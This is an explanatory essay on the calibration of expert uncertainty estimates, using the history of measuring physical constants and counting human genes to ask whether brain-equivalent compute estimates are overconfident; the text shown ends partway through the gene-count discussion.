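# Are expert estimates of brain-equivalent compute overconfident? The evidence from past scientific estimates

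## What a stated uncertainty claims and how it can be checked

Brain-equivalent compute is the amount of computation a machine would need to do what a human brain does. Researchers have published estimates of it for decades. Most are made by multiplying the number of synapses in the brain (the junctions where one nerve cell passes a signal to another) by how often signals cross them, then converting the result into computer operations. Much of the interest in these estimates comes from forecasting. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, two early forecasters of machine intelligence, asked when computers would reach the brain's level. Around 2020 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, took up the question to help it judge when advanced AI might arrive.

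No instrument can directly measure how much compute would match a human brain, so experts give their estimates as ranges. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a study for Open Philanthropy, found it plausible that somewhere between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second would be enough. Even a range that wide may be overconfident. We can judge this partly by looking at other fields where a good answer was found later, and checking whether experts' earlier ranges contained it. To score those ranges, we first have to know what an expert claims by giving one.

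### What "± 4" and "10¹³ to 10¹⁷" commit an author to

Suppose a surveyor reports that a lake is 50 ± 4 metres deep. The 50 is a best guess and the ± 4 is a stated uncertainty, which means little until the surveyor attaches a probability to it. In one common convention, the 4 is a standard uncertainty, or one standard deviation. If the surveyor's errors follow the bell curve, the true depth then has about a 68% chance of lying between 46 and 54 metres. *Expanded Uncertainty*, a chapter in the measurement guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, puts the chance at about 95% for two standard uncertainties on either side and 99.7% for three.

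Other laboratories print twice the standard uncertainty after the ± sign. NIST's *Reporting Uncertainty* gives the example of a 100-gram reference mass. For the same measurement, the laboratory can report a standard uncertainty of 0.35 milligrams, which corresponds to about 68% confidence, or write ± 0.70 milligrams, which corresponds to about 95%. A reader who mistakes one convention for the other will misjudge the uncertainty by a factor of two. These percentages are approximate because exact ones would require knowing how the errors in every input to the measurement are distributed.

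In a range such as 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, each step in the exponent is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, so the top of the range is ten thousand times the bottom. The natural middle is 10¹⁵, which is a hundred times the bottom and a hundredth of the top. It makes sense to measure errors on this scale in orders of magnitude, so an estimate of 10¹⁵ is off by one order of magnitude if the true value is 10¹⁶.

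Many published ranges carry no probability, so strictly speaking nobody can score them. Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, compared old population and energy forecasts with what later happened. The forecasters had published low, middle and high figures without probabilities, so Shlyakhter treated each span from low to high as a 68% range and used half its width as the standard uncertainty. This choice favours the forecasters, because if they had meant a 90% range, the same span would imply a smaller standard uncertainty and each miss would be larger relative to it.

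### Calibration

*Calibration of Probabilities* (1976), a review of the psychological research by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, sets out the standard way to judge stated probabilities. A person is well calibrated if, in the long run, 80% of the things they give an 80% chance turn out to be true. If only 70% do, the person is overconfident, and if 95% do, the person is underconfident.

A single miss doesn't show that an estimate was overconfident, because someone who gives a 70% chance to a statement that turns out to be false may still have judged well. Many misses can show it. In an example from Lichtenstein and colleagues, a judge gives a 70% chance to each of 10,000 independent statements and only 25 are true, so the judge is badly calibrated.

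For numerical quantities, researchers ask people for a low figure that the true value has a 1% chance of falling below, and a high figure that it has a 1% chance of exceeding. The surprise index is the share of true values that fall outside these 98% ranges, and for a well-calibrated person it is 2%. Researchers often also check the range meant to hold the middle half of the probability, which should contain half of the true values.

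A person can get a good calibration score while knowing very little. A weather forecaster who announced the yearly average chance of rain every morning would be well calibrated but useless. The score also depends on which questions are asked. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that a few deceptive questions, such as whether potatoes come from Ireland or Bolivia, can make a whole group look overconfident. A history of science assembled from its famous surprises would make scientists look overconfident in the same way.

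### A worked example

To compare misses across quantities measured in different units, Shlyakhter uses the normalized deviation:

x = (later value − old value) / old stated uncertainty

If the lake that the surveyor put at 50 ± 4 metres is actually 52 metres deep, x is 2/4, or 0.5. If it is 62 metres deep, x is 3. When the ± figure is a standard uncertainty and the errors follow the bell curve, x should lie between −1 and 1 about 68% of the time. A 98% range extends about 2.33 standard uncertainties on either side of the estimate, so an x above 2.33 or below −2.33 is a surprise.

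Here are a surveyor's depth estimates for ten invented lakes, in metres, with a later team's far more precise measurements. The surveyor's ± figures are standard uncertainties.

| Lake | Old estimate | Range | Later value | x | Inside the range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 ± 4 | 46–54 | 52 | +0.5 | yes |
| B | 120 ± 10 | 110–130 | 135 | +1.5 | no |
| C | 30 ± 2 | 28–32 | 29 | −0.5 | yes |
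| D | 80 ± 5 | 75–85 | 95 | +3.0 | no |
| E | 15 ± 1 | 14–16 | 15.2 | +0.2 | yes |
| F | 200 ± 20 | 180–220 | 170 | −1.5 | no |
| G | 64 ± 4 | 60–68 | 67 | +0.75 | yes |
| H | 45 ± 3 | 42–48 | 57 | +4.0 | no |
| I | 90 ± 10 | 80–100 | 94 | +0.4 | yes |
| J | 10 ± 2 | 8–12 | 15 | +2.5 | no |

Five of the ten later values fall inside the stated ranges, a hit rate of 50% where the surveyor had claimed about 68%. This is weak evidence of overconfidence, since a calibrated surveyor would do this badly or worse nearly one time in five. The large misses are stronger evidence. Lakes D, H and J miss by more than 2.33 times the stated uncertainty, which makes the surprise index 30%. If the errors were independent, a calibrated surveyor would get three or more surprises in ten lakes less than once in a thousand tries.

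They may not be independent, though. Eight of the ten deviations are positive, so the lakes tend to be deeper than the surveyor thought. Perhaps the sounding line had stretched, which moved its metre marks apart and made every depth read too shallow. This would be a systematic error, one that pushes every measurement made by one method in the same direction. Averaging repeated measurements reduces random errors, but it would not correct for a stretched line. Ten lakes measured with one bad line are also closer to one test of the surveyor than to ten.

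A stated uncertainty covers only the sources of error its author has thought of. NIST assumes that a laboratory has looked hard for systematic effects and corrected for each one it recognizes, so an effect that nobody recognizes is neither corrected for nor included in the ± figure. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) gives an example from LEP, a particle collider where physicists were measuring the mass of the Z boson. Stray current from the local electric railway was flowing through the collider's vacuum pipe and disturbing its magnetic field, but for five years none of the physicists considered the trains as a source of error.

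### Operations, and the rate of operations

Estimates of brain-equivalent compute use the floating point operation (FLOP), which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these a computer performs each second. Mixing up the two causes much confusion. FLOP measures an amount of computation and FLOP/s measures a rate, like litres and litres per second.

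The distinction matters because an AI model uses computation both when it runs, turning an input into an answer, and when it is trained, which means adjusting it over a very large number of runs until its answers are good. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image classifier that takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much. The V100, a chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020, performs roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At full speed it would label a picture in a ten-thousandth of a second and train the model in about 28 hours.

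A brain-compute estimate gives the rate, in FLOP/s, at which a computer would have to run to match what a brain does. A training-requirement estimate gives the total FLOP needed to produce an AI system of human-level ability. Because training consists largely of running the model repeatedly, some forecasters use the rate to estimate the total, and any error in the rate then carries over into the total. Neither estimate covers everything a machine needs. Carlsmith assumes ample memory and fast enough connections, so a real computer could reach the required FLOP/s and still fail because it lacked one of these.

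### Three things "brain-equivalent" can mean

Carlsmith illustrates the ambiguity with an analogy. A town wants to build a bridge, and its only model is an old bridge nearby. If the old bridge is brick, the town can count the bricks and conclude that, say, 100,000 are enough, though a better design might need far fewer. If the old bridge is steel, the question of how many bricks it is equivalent to has no answer until the person asking explains what the number is for.

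Claims about the brain differ in the same way. One estimate may give an amount of computation that is enough to do what the brain does, another the least amount that is enough, and a third the amount the brain itself performs. Carlsmith's range is for an amount that is enough, which Carlsmith says is generally easier to show than that an amount is strictly required.

The amount of computation the brain itself performs is the hardest to pin down, because it depends on what counts as an operation. Ion channels, the tiny gates in a nerve cell's membrane, open and close far more often than signals cross synapses, and either event could count. A chip's work can also be described in several ways, as transistors switching, as logic gates or as whole additions. Unlike the brain, though, a chip has a unit designed to perform FLOPs, which anyone can count.

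Building a machine could test only claims about how much compute is enough to match a human brain, or about the least that would be enough. If engineers built a machine that did everything a human brain can do while running at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, they would show that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is enough and that the minimum is no higher. They would not learn how many operations a brain performs, because their machine might work on entirely different principles.

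Even these tests can either prove or refute each claim, but not both. A machine that succeeded at 10¹⁴ would refute the claim that 10¹⁵ is the least amount needed, but no machine could prove that claim, because someone might always find a more efficient design. One success at or below 10¹⁵ would prove the claim that 10¹⁵ is enough, but failures could not refute it, because Carlsmith and others say only that it is enough with the right software. So before judging a brain-compute estimate wrong, people have to establish which claim its author was making.

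### Four ways to check an estimate

The most direct way to check a stated uncertainty is to measure the quantity again with a better instrument and calculate x from the new value. The new value has to be much more precise than the old one, or the gap between them may come from an error in the new one. Shlyakhter accepted only physical measurements whose uncertainty had shrunk at least fourfold, and also dropped cases where x exceeded 10 to exclude most blunders, such as copying mistakes. Dropping those cases makes the record look better than it was. Even a much more precise value can be wrong. Bailey points out that physicists usually know what earlier experiments found, and that this may influence their own results.

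Some quantities are counts, such as the number of genes in the human genome or cells in the brain. Early figures extrapolate from a sample and can be checked against later, more complete counts. A difference between the two can reveal a bad extrapolation, but if the definition of a gene has changed in the meantime, part of the difference comes from counting different things.

We can check estimates of brain compute and training requirements against a working machine, within the one-sided limits described above. The check also requires agreement on what the machine has to do. If a system matches people at some tasks and fails at others, it is evidence about the estimate only for the tasks it matches.

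When there is no later value to compare against, stated uncertainties can still be checked by comparing independent estimates. Bailey divides the gap between two measurements of the same quantity by their combined uncertainty, which is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two ± figures. If one team puts a lake's depth at 50 ± 3 metres and another at 60 ± 4, the gap is 10, the combined uncertainty is 5, and the result is 2. If both teams are calibrated and their errors follow a bell curve, a gap at least that large should occur less than 5% of the time. If such gaps are common across many pairs, some of the stated ranges must be too narrow, even if nobody knows the true values.

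The method can't identify which team is wrong, and agreement between teams is only weak evidence that they are right. Two surveyors who share a stretched measuring line will agree closely and both be wrong. Carlsmith raises this problem about the brain estimates that multiply synapses by signals. These estimates differ mainly in their input numbers, so if the basic approach is mistaken, they are all mistaken.

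## Physical constants: published uncertainties compared with later measurements

Physical constants are the cleanest test of stated uncertainties. Physicists have measured some of them repeatedly for more than a century, usually publishing an uncertainty with each value, and a few now have exact values. In 1983 physicists defined the metre in terms of the speed of light, which fixed that speed at 299,792.458 kilometres per second, so older measurements can be checked against it.

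### The speed of light

In 1929 Raymond Birge, a physicist at Berkeley, published a table of best values for thirty-one constants. His ± figures were probable errors, meaning the true value was as likely to lie outside the range as inside it. If errors follow the bell curve, multiplying a probable error by 1.48 gives the standard uncertainty.

*Assessing accuracy in measurement* (Grégis, 2018) reconstructs how Birge chose his figure for the speed of light from three results. Albert Michelson had timed light with a rotating mirror and got 299,796 ± 4 km/s. Edward Rosa and Noah Dorsey had derived 299,790 ± 10 km/s from electrical measurements, and Jean Mercier had derived 299,700 ± 30 km/s from electrical waves on a pair of copper wires. Mercier's range was far below the other two, and Birge dropped his result, citing uncertainties in the theory behind the method. Birge then found that Rosa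 and Dorsey's result hardly changed the average and adopted Michelson's figure unchanged.

Michelson's figure for the speed of light was 3.5 km/s too high, so the true value lay just inside its published uncertainty range, while Mercier's was off by 92 km/s.

Birge's 1941 table gave a worse value, 299,776 ± 4 km/s. Michelson had died before finishing a new experiment in a mile-long vacuum tube, and Francis Pease and Fred Pearson had completed it. Time magazine reported their average as 186,270.75 miles per second, or about 299,774 km/s. Other measurements between 1935 and 1941 gave similar values, and the new recommended value followed them.

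| Result | Value and probable error (km/s) | Later value minus old value | Distance in standard uncertainties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa and Dorsey, 1907 | 299,790 ± 10 | +2.5 | +0.2 |
| Mercier, 1924 | 299,700 ± 30 | +92.5 | +2.1 |
| Birge, 1929 (Michelson's value) | 299,796 ± 4 | −3.5 | −0.6 |
| Birge, 1941 | 299,776 ± 4 | +16.5 | +2.8 |

The 1941 value for the speed of light was almost five times further from the truth than the 1929 value, but it had the same stated uncertainty. It was off by 2.8 standard uncertainties, and a well-calibrated estimate would be off by that much less than 1% of the time. In 1933, Pease and Pearson had already reported a systematic drift in their measurements, large enough that people asked whether the speed of light was constant.

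### Six methods that shared an error

Birge's 1929 estimate of the Planck constant, which relates the energy of light to its frequency, turned out worse, even though the evidence looked better. Six different methods gave values that agreed, so there was no reason to discard any. Birge averaged them, weighting each value by one over the square of its probable error, which is still the standard rule. Under this rule, a laboratory that halves its stated error quadruples the weight of its value, whether or not the smaller error is justified.

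Birge estimated Planck's constant at 6.547 ± 0.008, in units of 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, where 0.008 is the probable error. Physicists fixed the value by definition in 2019 at 6.626, so Birge was off by almost ten probable errors, or 6.7 standard uncertainties.

Much of the error came from the value used for the charge of the electron, e. Grégis notes that all six methods depended on it. The best value came from Robert Millikan's oil-drop experiments. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2002, first published in 1986) reports that Millikan's 1912 result was off by 0.6%, or three standard deviations, because he used a faulty value for the viscosity of air.

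The effect on the Planck constant, h, follows from the formula behind the first method. That method used the Rydberg constant, which describes the colours of light that atoms emit and which physicists could measure very precisely:

R = 2π²e⁵ / (h³c² · e/m)

Here c is the speed of light and e/m is the electron's charge divided by its mass, which Birge took from separate experiments. With R, c and e/m held fixed, h³ is proportional to e⁵, so h is proportional to e to the power 5/3. An e that is 0.6% too low therefore makes h about 1.0% too low, compared with the actual error of 1.2% in Birge's h, which was also too low.

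An error in the value used for the viscosity of air made e wrong, and with it a constant unrelated to air. Comparing the six methods could not reveal the error because it affected all six.

### Why a laboratory's ± figure falls short

In *Systematic errors in physical constants* (1961), William Youden, a statistician who advised the US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), observed that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their values almost always differed by a large multiple of the error either had estimated. He remarked that the calculated errors had as little to do with the real ones as the neatness of the laboratory did.

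The laboratories had usually estimated their uncertainties by repeating a measurement on one apparatus and seeing how much the results varied, which captures only random error. Youden's example was a Canadian measurement of the acceleration due to gravity, in which the experimenters made 32 drops using one measuring rule and 32 using another. The averages were 980.6139 and 980.6124 cm/s², a difference about eight times what would be expected from the variation within each set. An experimenter with only one rule could not have detected this difference.

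An apparatus has many such parts, and Youden worked out how their errors add up. Suppose each of ten components is equally likely to push the result up or down by one unit. The errors sometimes cancel, but they add up to four units or more about a third of the time, and to six or more about one time in nine. Taking more readings does not reduce this error. An experimenter who knew about all ten could combine them by the usual square-root rule and state a fair uncertainty of about 3.2 units. The stated uncertainty comes out too small when the experimenter leaves some components out or trusts the supplier's accuracy figures for them.

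Youden also asked how much two laboratories' results can tell us when we have no other information. If each result is as likely to be too high as too low, there is a 50% chance that the true value lies between them. To be 95% sure of including it, we would have to extend the interval between the results by six times its width on each side, assuming that errors between laboratories follow the bell curve. With a third laboratory, the true value lies between the lowest and highest results 75% of the time, and extending the interval by its own width on each side is enough for 95%.

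All of this assumes that the laboratories' errors are independent. Youden conceded that a defect in the theory could bias every result in the same direction, and Birge's six values for the Planck constant show that a shared input can also do so.

According to Youden, experimenters reported small uncertainties partly because they hoped others would give their results more weight.

### How often the old ranges missed

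Examples like these could be a biased selection, so Henrion and Fischhoff looked at the record as a whole. They compared older measurements and recommended values with later, more precise ones and calculated the surprise index, which should be 2%. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) summarizes the result as a surprise index of between about 10% and 40%, depending on the set of measurements. Physicists therefore did only somewhat better than people who give ranges for general quantities in psychology experiments, for whom the paper reports 20% to 45%.

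Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, repeated the exercise with 340 pairs of old and new values from particle and nuclear physics. In one pair, the recommended mass of the electron went from 0.510976 ± 0.000007 MeV/c² in 1961 to 0.51099906 by 1990, a change of 3.3 times the 1961 standard uncertainty. Across the three data sets, between 15% and 30% of the later values were more than two standard uncertainties from the old ones, where a normal distribution predicts 5%. About 5% were more than four away, roughly 700 times the predicted share.

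Later measurements were more accurate, but their stated uncertainties were no more reliable. Shlyakhter tracked successive measurements of the neutron's lifetime and found that the errors shrank over the years, but the stated uncertainties shrank just as fast. As a result, many of the newer values were still off by more than two stated uncertainties.

The pattern also appears outside frontier physics laboratories. Lawyers needed to know whether soil data from a former uranium plant in Fernald, Ohio, would stand up in litigation, so they had about 200 measurements repeated on the same samples. The differences between the original and repeated measurements, divided by the original stated errors, were distributed much like the errors in nuclear physics.

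### Shlyakhter's model and the parameter u

Shlyakhter tested whether physicists all understate their uncertainty by the same factor, and found that this model fitted the data very poorly. Under the model, errors would follow a wider bell curve than the published uncertainties imply, and multiplying every ± figure by a constant would correct the overconfidence. The data had too many large misses relative to moderate ones to fit such a curve.

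Shlyakhter's alternative is to let the factor vary from one measurement to the next. Call it t, the true standard uncertainty divided by the stated one. If t is 1, the physicist got the uncertainty right. If t is 3, the error is typically three times as large as advertised, and the normalized deviation x follows a bell curve three times too wide. Nobody knows t for a given measurement, so the model treats it as random. It never falls below 1, on the assumption that experts are overconfident or accurate but not underconfident, and above 1 it follows half of a bell curve:

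f(t) ∝ exp(−(t − 1)² / 2u²), for t greater than 1

The parameter u sets how far t tends to exceed 1. When u is 0, every stated uncertainty is correct. When u is 1, the true uncertainty averages 1.8 times the stated one, and when u is 3, it averages 3.4 times. Hammitt and Shlyakhter suggest reading u loosely as the ratio of unsuspected errors to the errors the author allowed for.

To get the overall distribution of x, one averages the bell curves for all possible values of t:

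p(x) = ∫ f(t) · [1 / (t√(2π))] · exp(−x² / 2t²) dt

A large miss x can result from very bad luck when the stated uncertainty was about right, or from ordinary luck when it was much too small. The probability of a miss of size x for a given t includes the factor exp(−x²/2t²), which grows with t. The probability of t itself contributes a factor of roughly exp(−t²/2u²), which shrinks as t grows. The product of the two factors is greatest at t² = u|x|, where each equals exp(−|x|/2u), so the product is exp(−|x|/u).

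The probability of a large miss therefore falls exponentially, with x in the exponent where the bell curve has x². Each additional standard uncertainty cuts the probability by the same factor, whereas on a bell curve the factor keeps growing, so very large misses are more likely than a bell curve would predict. The table compares the two curves.

| | Bell curve (u = 0) | u = 1 | u = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
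| Chance of missing by more than 2 stated uncertainties | 5% | about 25% | almost 50% |
| Surprise index | 2% | about 19% | about 42% |
| Stated uncertainties needed on each side for a true 95% range | 1.96 | 3.8 | about 8 |

Shlyakhter found that a u of about 1 best fit the physical measurements and the Ohio soil data, while a u of about 3 best fit United Nations population projections and US government energy projections. For a range to contain the true value 95% of the time, a reader would have to roughly double the 95% range printed in a physics paper and multiply the one in an energy forecast by about four. The same procedure can widen the range of any new estimate, including one of brain compute, if the past cases resemble it.

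The fitted values have several limitations. For the energy projections, Shlyakhter first set aside 144 of 544 cases because they missed by more than 100 stated uncertainties, so u = 3 describes only the remaining cases, about three quarters of the record. The exponential curve for the physics data passed formal tests only for misses smaller than four stated uncertainties, and other curves may fit larger misses better. The model also assumes that t never falls below 1, but Hammitt and Shlyakhter point out that some forecasts are underconfident and suggest trying versions that allow for this.

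### A larger record without known answers

The comparisons so far treat a later value as the truth. Bailey avoids this by comparing pairs of measurements and expressing each gap in units of their combined uncertainty. The study covered 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, nuclear physics, particle physics and comparisons between laboratories, with at least five independent measurements of each quantity. Bailey also examined a separate set of 320 measurements of seven physical constants, including the speed of light and the Planck constant.

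| Data | Gap above 2 | Gap above 3 | Gap above 5 | Tail exponent ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 23% | 12% | 1.6 |
| Physical constants | 22% | 14% | 7.8% | 1.8 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% | 2.0 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% | 2.8 |
| Medicine | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% | 3.3 |
| Bell curve | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% | infinite |

For the physical constants, 7.8% of pairs of measurements disagreed by more than five combined uncertainties. If the published uncertainties had been right and the errors had followed the bell curve, fewer than one pair in a million would have disagreed by that much.

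The last column describes how quickly large disagreements become rarer. Bailey found that the data fitted a family of curves called Student's t, which have heavy tails when ν is small. Far from the centre, doubling the size of a disagreement divides its probability by about 2 to the power ν, which is about 3.5 for the constants. These tails are heavier than Shlyakhter's exponential, and Bailey suggests that earlier studies found exponential tails partly because they left out some of the worst measurements.

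Bailey's physics data complicate the idea that experts simply understate their errors, because typical errors were slightly smaller than the stated uncertainties implied. Either physicists slightly overstate their ordinary errors, or their results are not fully independent and agree too well. The failures are concentrated in a minority of measurements with very large errors, so a stated range can be accurate for typical errors and still understate the largest ones.

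Much of the heavy tail comes from Newton's gravitational constant, G, which is notoriously hard to measure. In 1996 PTB, Germany's national metrology institute, reported a value 50 standard uncertainties from the accepted one, and it took eight years to trace the problem to a plausible but wrong assumption about a piece of equipment. G supplies 89 of the 320 measurements of constants. Without it, ν rises from 1.8 to 3.2 ± 0.5, so the tail shrinks but doesn't disappear. The curve fitted without G implies that about 1% of the remaining pairs disagree by more than five combined uncertainties. The true share is probably higher, because the curve fitted to all seven constants implies about 4%, while Bailey counted 7.8%.

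Age and carelessness don't explain the record either. The comparisons between laboratories had the heaviest tails, and 93% of those measurements were less than 16 years old when Bailey did the study. Some errors were blunders, such as one laboratory's report of 139,352 ± 0.82 units of radioactivity in a water sample that contained about 31. But very careful people also made errors. At NIST, a ring that held samples in position slipped slowly over 35 years, and NIST staff published several half-lives that disagreed with everyone else's before anyone noticed the slip.

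Bailey found one group whose results came close to the bell curve. When six leading national laboratories, including PTB and NIST, compared their standards for quantities such as length, mass and electrical units, ν was about 10. At that value, about 0.1% of pairs disagree by more than five combined uncertainties, which is still more than a thousand times the bell-curve rate. These laboratories share methods and compare results regularly. But the same six did no better than anyone else at chemical analyses such as measuring mercury in salmon, where ν was about 2, so their good record was specific to certain kinds of measurement.

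Even the good record may make published uncertainties look more reliable than they are. Laboratories that use the same methods can agree and all be wrong. Bailey also mentions a comparison in which the results for one quantity were never published because some laboratories had reported "incorrect results".

### Results that cluster near earlier results

The speed-of-light measurements of the late 1930s agreed with one another and were all about 17 km/s too low. Physicists call this the bandwagon effect. It can happen without cheating, because experimenters look for mistakes when a result is unexpected and are more likely to stop looking and publish when it matches the accepted value. The errors that remain therefore tend to be those that bring results closer to that value.

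Bailey found some evidence in the physics data that knowledge of earlier results reduces disagreement. Two measurements of the same quantity were more likely to agree if physicists had published them close together. Bailey found no such pattern in medicine. Laboratories in organized comparisons, which don't know the expected value or each other's results, disagreed more often than the physicists did. That difference fits this explanation, though part of it may come from the kinds of things they measured.

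A change in methods can also produce results far from earlier measurements that agreed with each other. Henrion and Fischhoff describe this happening with a number that measures how strongly certain particle decays violate a symmetry between matter and antimatter. Six measurements before 1973 agreed reasonably well. Later, more accurate measurements also agreed with each other, but they were about seven standard deviations from the earlier average, and nobody could find an experimental reason for the difference.

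Scepticism about surprising results does catch errors. In 2011 the OPERA collaboration announced, with a very small stated uncertainty, that neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light. As Grégis recounts, many scientists, including some of the collaboration's own members, didn't believe it. Within about a year they had found faults in the experiment. But an equally faulty experiment with an unsurprising result would not have prompted the same search for errors.

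Bailey attributes the heavy tails to the limits of this kind of checking. Researchers check a result by varying the conditions and seeing whether the answer holds. These checks usually reveal large hidden errors, and the more independent checks there are, the fewer large errors go undetected. In Bailey's model, ν is one less than the number of independent checks, plus a small positive amount that depends on how common large errors are to begin with. A ν of about 2 therefore implies fewer than three independent checks. A laboratory's dozens of checks may amount to only a few independent ones if they share the same apparatus, theory and people.

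### Safety or precision

The people who compiled the tables of constants knew about the problem. Grégis quotes Barry Taylor and two colleagues, who produced an influential set of values in 1969, warning that such tables rest on data that no longer include most of the inconsistent results. The remaining results agree so well that the final values look certain, they wrote, but "such confidence is not justified!" Two years later Taylor wrote that this had usually been the case.

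At a 1970 conference at the National Bureau of Standards, the astrophysicist Peter Bender proposed a way for compilers of physical constants to handle conflicting results. When two results disagree, either may be wrong, or both may have understated their uncertainties. Bender wanted the compilers to assign each possibility a probability and average over them, so that the published uncertainty would reflect the chance that they had discarded the wrong result.

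Taylor rejected the idea, arguing that publishing safe numbers mattered less than reviewing experiments critically, exposing mistakes and testing whether the theories of physics fit together. Taylor thought that few users needed the last decimal places, and that those who did would go back to the original papers. Wider ranges, in Taylor's view, would also make it harder to notice contradictions and find the errors or new physics behind them. Taylor described the 1969 values as "the best possible cutting tool" for people who knew they might cut themselves. Richard Cohen and Jesse DuMond, who compiled earlier tables, had made a similar case in 1965, calling the habit of overstating errors for safety an "unworthy timidity".

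A range wide enough to cover all three results for the speed of light in Birge's 1929 table would have been about 299,735 ± 65 km/s. Both this range and the one Birge published contain the true value, but this one would have been sixteen times wider. For the Planck constant, Bender's method would have changed nothing, because the six results agreed and there was no discrepancy to average over.

Taylor's defence explains why compilers accepted narrow ranges on recommended values, but it doesn't account for the whole record. Youden's laboratories and most of Bailey's pairs involve individual measurements, and those experimenters had not agreed to trade safety for precision. Choosing narrow ranges on purpose also doesn't make them calibrated. A reader who doesn't know about the policy and assumes such a range has a 68% chance of containing the true value will still be misled.

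The policy also works only if somebody later makes a better measurement. Physicists could risk being wrong about the Planck constant in 1929 because others were going to measure it again. But Grégis points out that people who test drinking water or judge the strength of an aircraft wing have to act on the number they have. It helps them little that later work will probably correct it.

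## Human genes and brain cells: counts that were revised after a figure had settled

Scientists also quoted figures for the number of human genes for years before anyone could measure it well. Salzberg (2018) recalls in *Open questions* that when the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read out human DNA, began in 1990, its planners wrote of "the estimated 100,000 human genes". Today's catalogues list about 20,000. Neuroscientists wrote for decades that the human brain has 100 billion neurons and ten times as many glia, the brain's other main kind of cell. The neuron figure was probably somewhat too high, and the glia figure was too high by a factor of more than ten.

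Physicists usually published a margin of error with each constant, but many of the people who counted genes and cells published only a single number. They also usually counted something easier to count instead, then applied a conversion factor. Researchers estimate brain compute in much the same way, by converting signals at synapses into computer operations, so in this respect the gene count is a closer parallel than the speed of light.

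### What counts as a gene, and how many there are

Most researchers who estimated the number of human genes meant protein-coding genes. A cell copies such a gene into messenger RNA and uses the copy as instructions for building a protein. Cells can cut and rejoin the RNA in different ways, so one gene can produce several proteins, but the researchers agreed to count all the versions from one stretch of DNA as one gene.

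*The Gene Guessing Game* (Dunham, 2000) reviewed estimates of the human gene count just before the first draft of the human genome came out. Geneticists already had reliable counts for yeast (6,200 genes), the fruit fly (13,600) and a roundworm (19,000). Human genes were harder to find because they are spread over much longer stretches of DNA, with long non-coding gaps between the coding parts, which confused gene-finding software. The genome also contains many pseudogenes, defunct copies of genes that look much like working ones.

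In *The state of the human coding gene catalogues*, Maquedano, Cerdán-Vélez and Tress (2025) merged the three main catalogues of human protein-coding genes, each of which lists between 19,950 and 20,484. The merged list has 21,871 genes, but only 19,268 appear in all three catalogues. Maquedano and colleagues think that as many as 3,000 of the listed genes may not code for proteins, which would leave just under 19,000. So 20,000, give or take 10%, is a reasonable figure to compare the older estimates with.

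### Dividing the genome by the length of a gene

The simplest way to get 100,000 genes was to divide the length of the human genome, about 3 billion letters, by an assumed average gene length of 30,000 letters. Dunham cites the biologist Walter Gilbert for this calculation.

Gilbert's figure for the length of a gene was nearly right. Geneticists who sequenced chromosomes 21 and 22, the two smallest, found that the average gene was at least 28,000 letters long. But dividing the genome's length by the length of a gene gives the right count only if genes fill the whole genome, and on those two chromosomes they took up 32.4% of the DNA. Dunham's correction for this lowers the total to about 35,000.

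The figure of 100,000 also came from a textbook. Early experimenters had measured how quickly RNA from cells paired up with matching DNA, which indicates how many different messages the cells contain. One edition of Benjamin Lewin's *Genes* used such data to conclude that humans probably had 20,000 to 40,000 genes and certainly no more than 100,000. The next two editions gave the upper limit, 100,000, as the estimate.

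### Islands next to genes

In 1993 Francisco Antequera and Adrian Bird counted CpG islands, chemically distinctive stretches of DNA about 1,000 letters long that lie at the start of many genes. They separated the islands from the rest of the genome, measured how much DNA the islands contained, applied several corrections and estimated that there were 45,000. Of the genes then known, 56% had an island, so they divided 45,000 by 0.56 and got about 80,000 genes.

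Antequera and Bird also ran the analysis on the mouse and got 80,000 again. The match was weaker confirmation than it looked, because both results came from the same procedure and a mistake in it could have affected both. Dunham suspected that the number of islands was too high and doubted that every island marked a gene. On chromosome 22, some pseudogenes and repetitive stretches had island-like sequences, and some genes had more than one island. If 56% of genes have an island at their start, 20,000 genes would have only about 11,000 such islands, a quarter of the number Antequera and Bird had calculated.

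Incyte Genomics used the same reasoning with 75,000 islands and a share of 53%, and announced that there might be more than 140,000 genes. The company did not publish the data, so nobody outside it could check them.

### Counting fragments of RNA

Other researchers worked from the RNA. They collected messenger RNA from many tissues and read a short piece of each molecule, called an expressed sequence tag. Software then grouped overlapping pieces into clusters. Ideally each cluster would correspond to one gene, but no collection covers every gene, so the researchers had to estimate how many were missing. Dunham sets out the formula:

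G = N₁ · N₂ / M₂

Here G is the total number of genes, N₁ is the number of genes in a representative sample whose full sequences are known, N₂ is the number of clusters, and M₂ is the number of clusters that match a gene in the sample. The sample contains N₁/G of all genes, so it should match the same fraction of the clusters, M₂/N₂. Setting the two fractions equal and solving for G gives the formula.

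Suppose there are 20,000 genes, and a team has 10,000 clusters, each from a different gene, and the full sequences of 1,000 genes. Those 1,000 are 5% of all genes, so they should match 5% of the clusters, or 500. The formula gives 1,000 × 10,000 / 500 = 20,000, the correct number.

Suppose the software fails to merge fragments from the two ends of the same RNA because they don't overlap. Each gene then produces two clusters, and N₂ doubles to 20,000. If both clusters match for each of the 500 genes that matched before, M₂ also doubles and the estimate is still 20,000. But if the sampled sequences are incomplete and only one of the two clusters matches, M₂ stays at 500 and the formula gives 40,000. The same thing happens if the team counts genes with a match instead of matching clusters.

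| Invented case (true total 20,000) | N₁ | N₂ | M₂ | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster per gene | 1,000 | 10,000 | 500 | 20,000 |
| Two clusters per gene, both match | 1,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Two clusters per gene, one matches | 1,000 | 20,000 | 500 | 40,000 |
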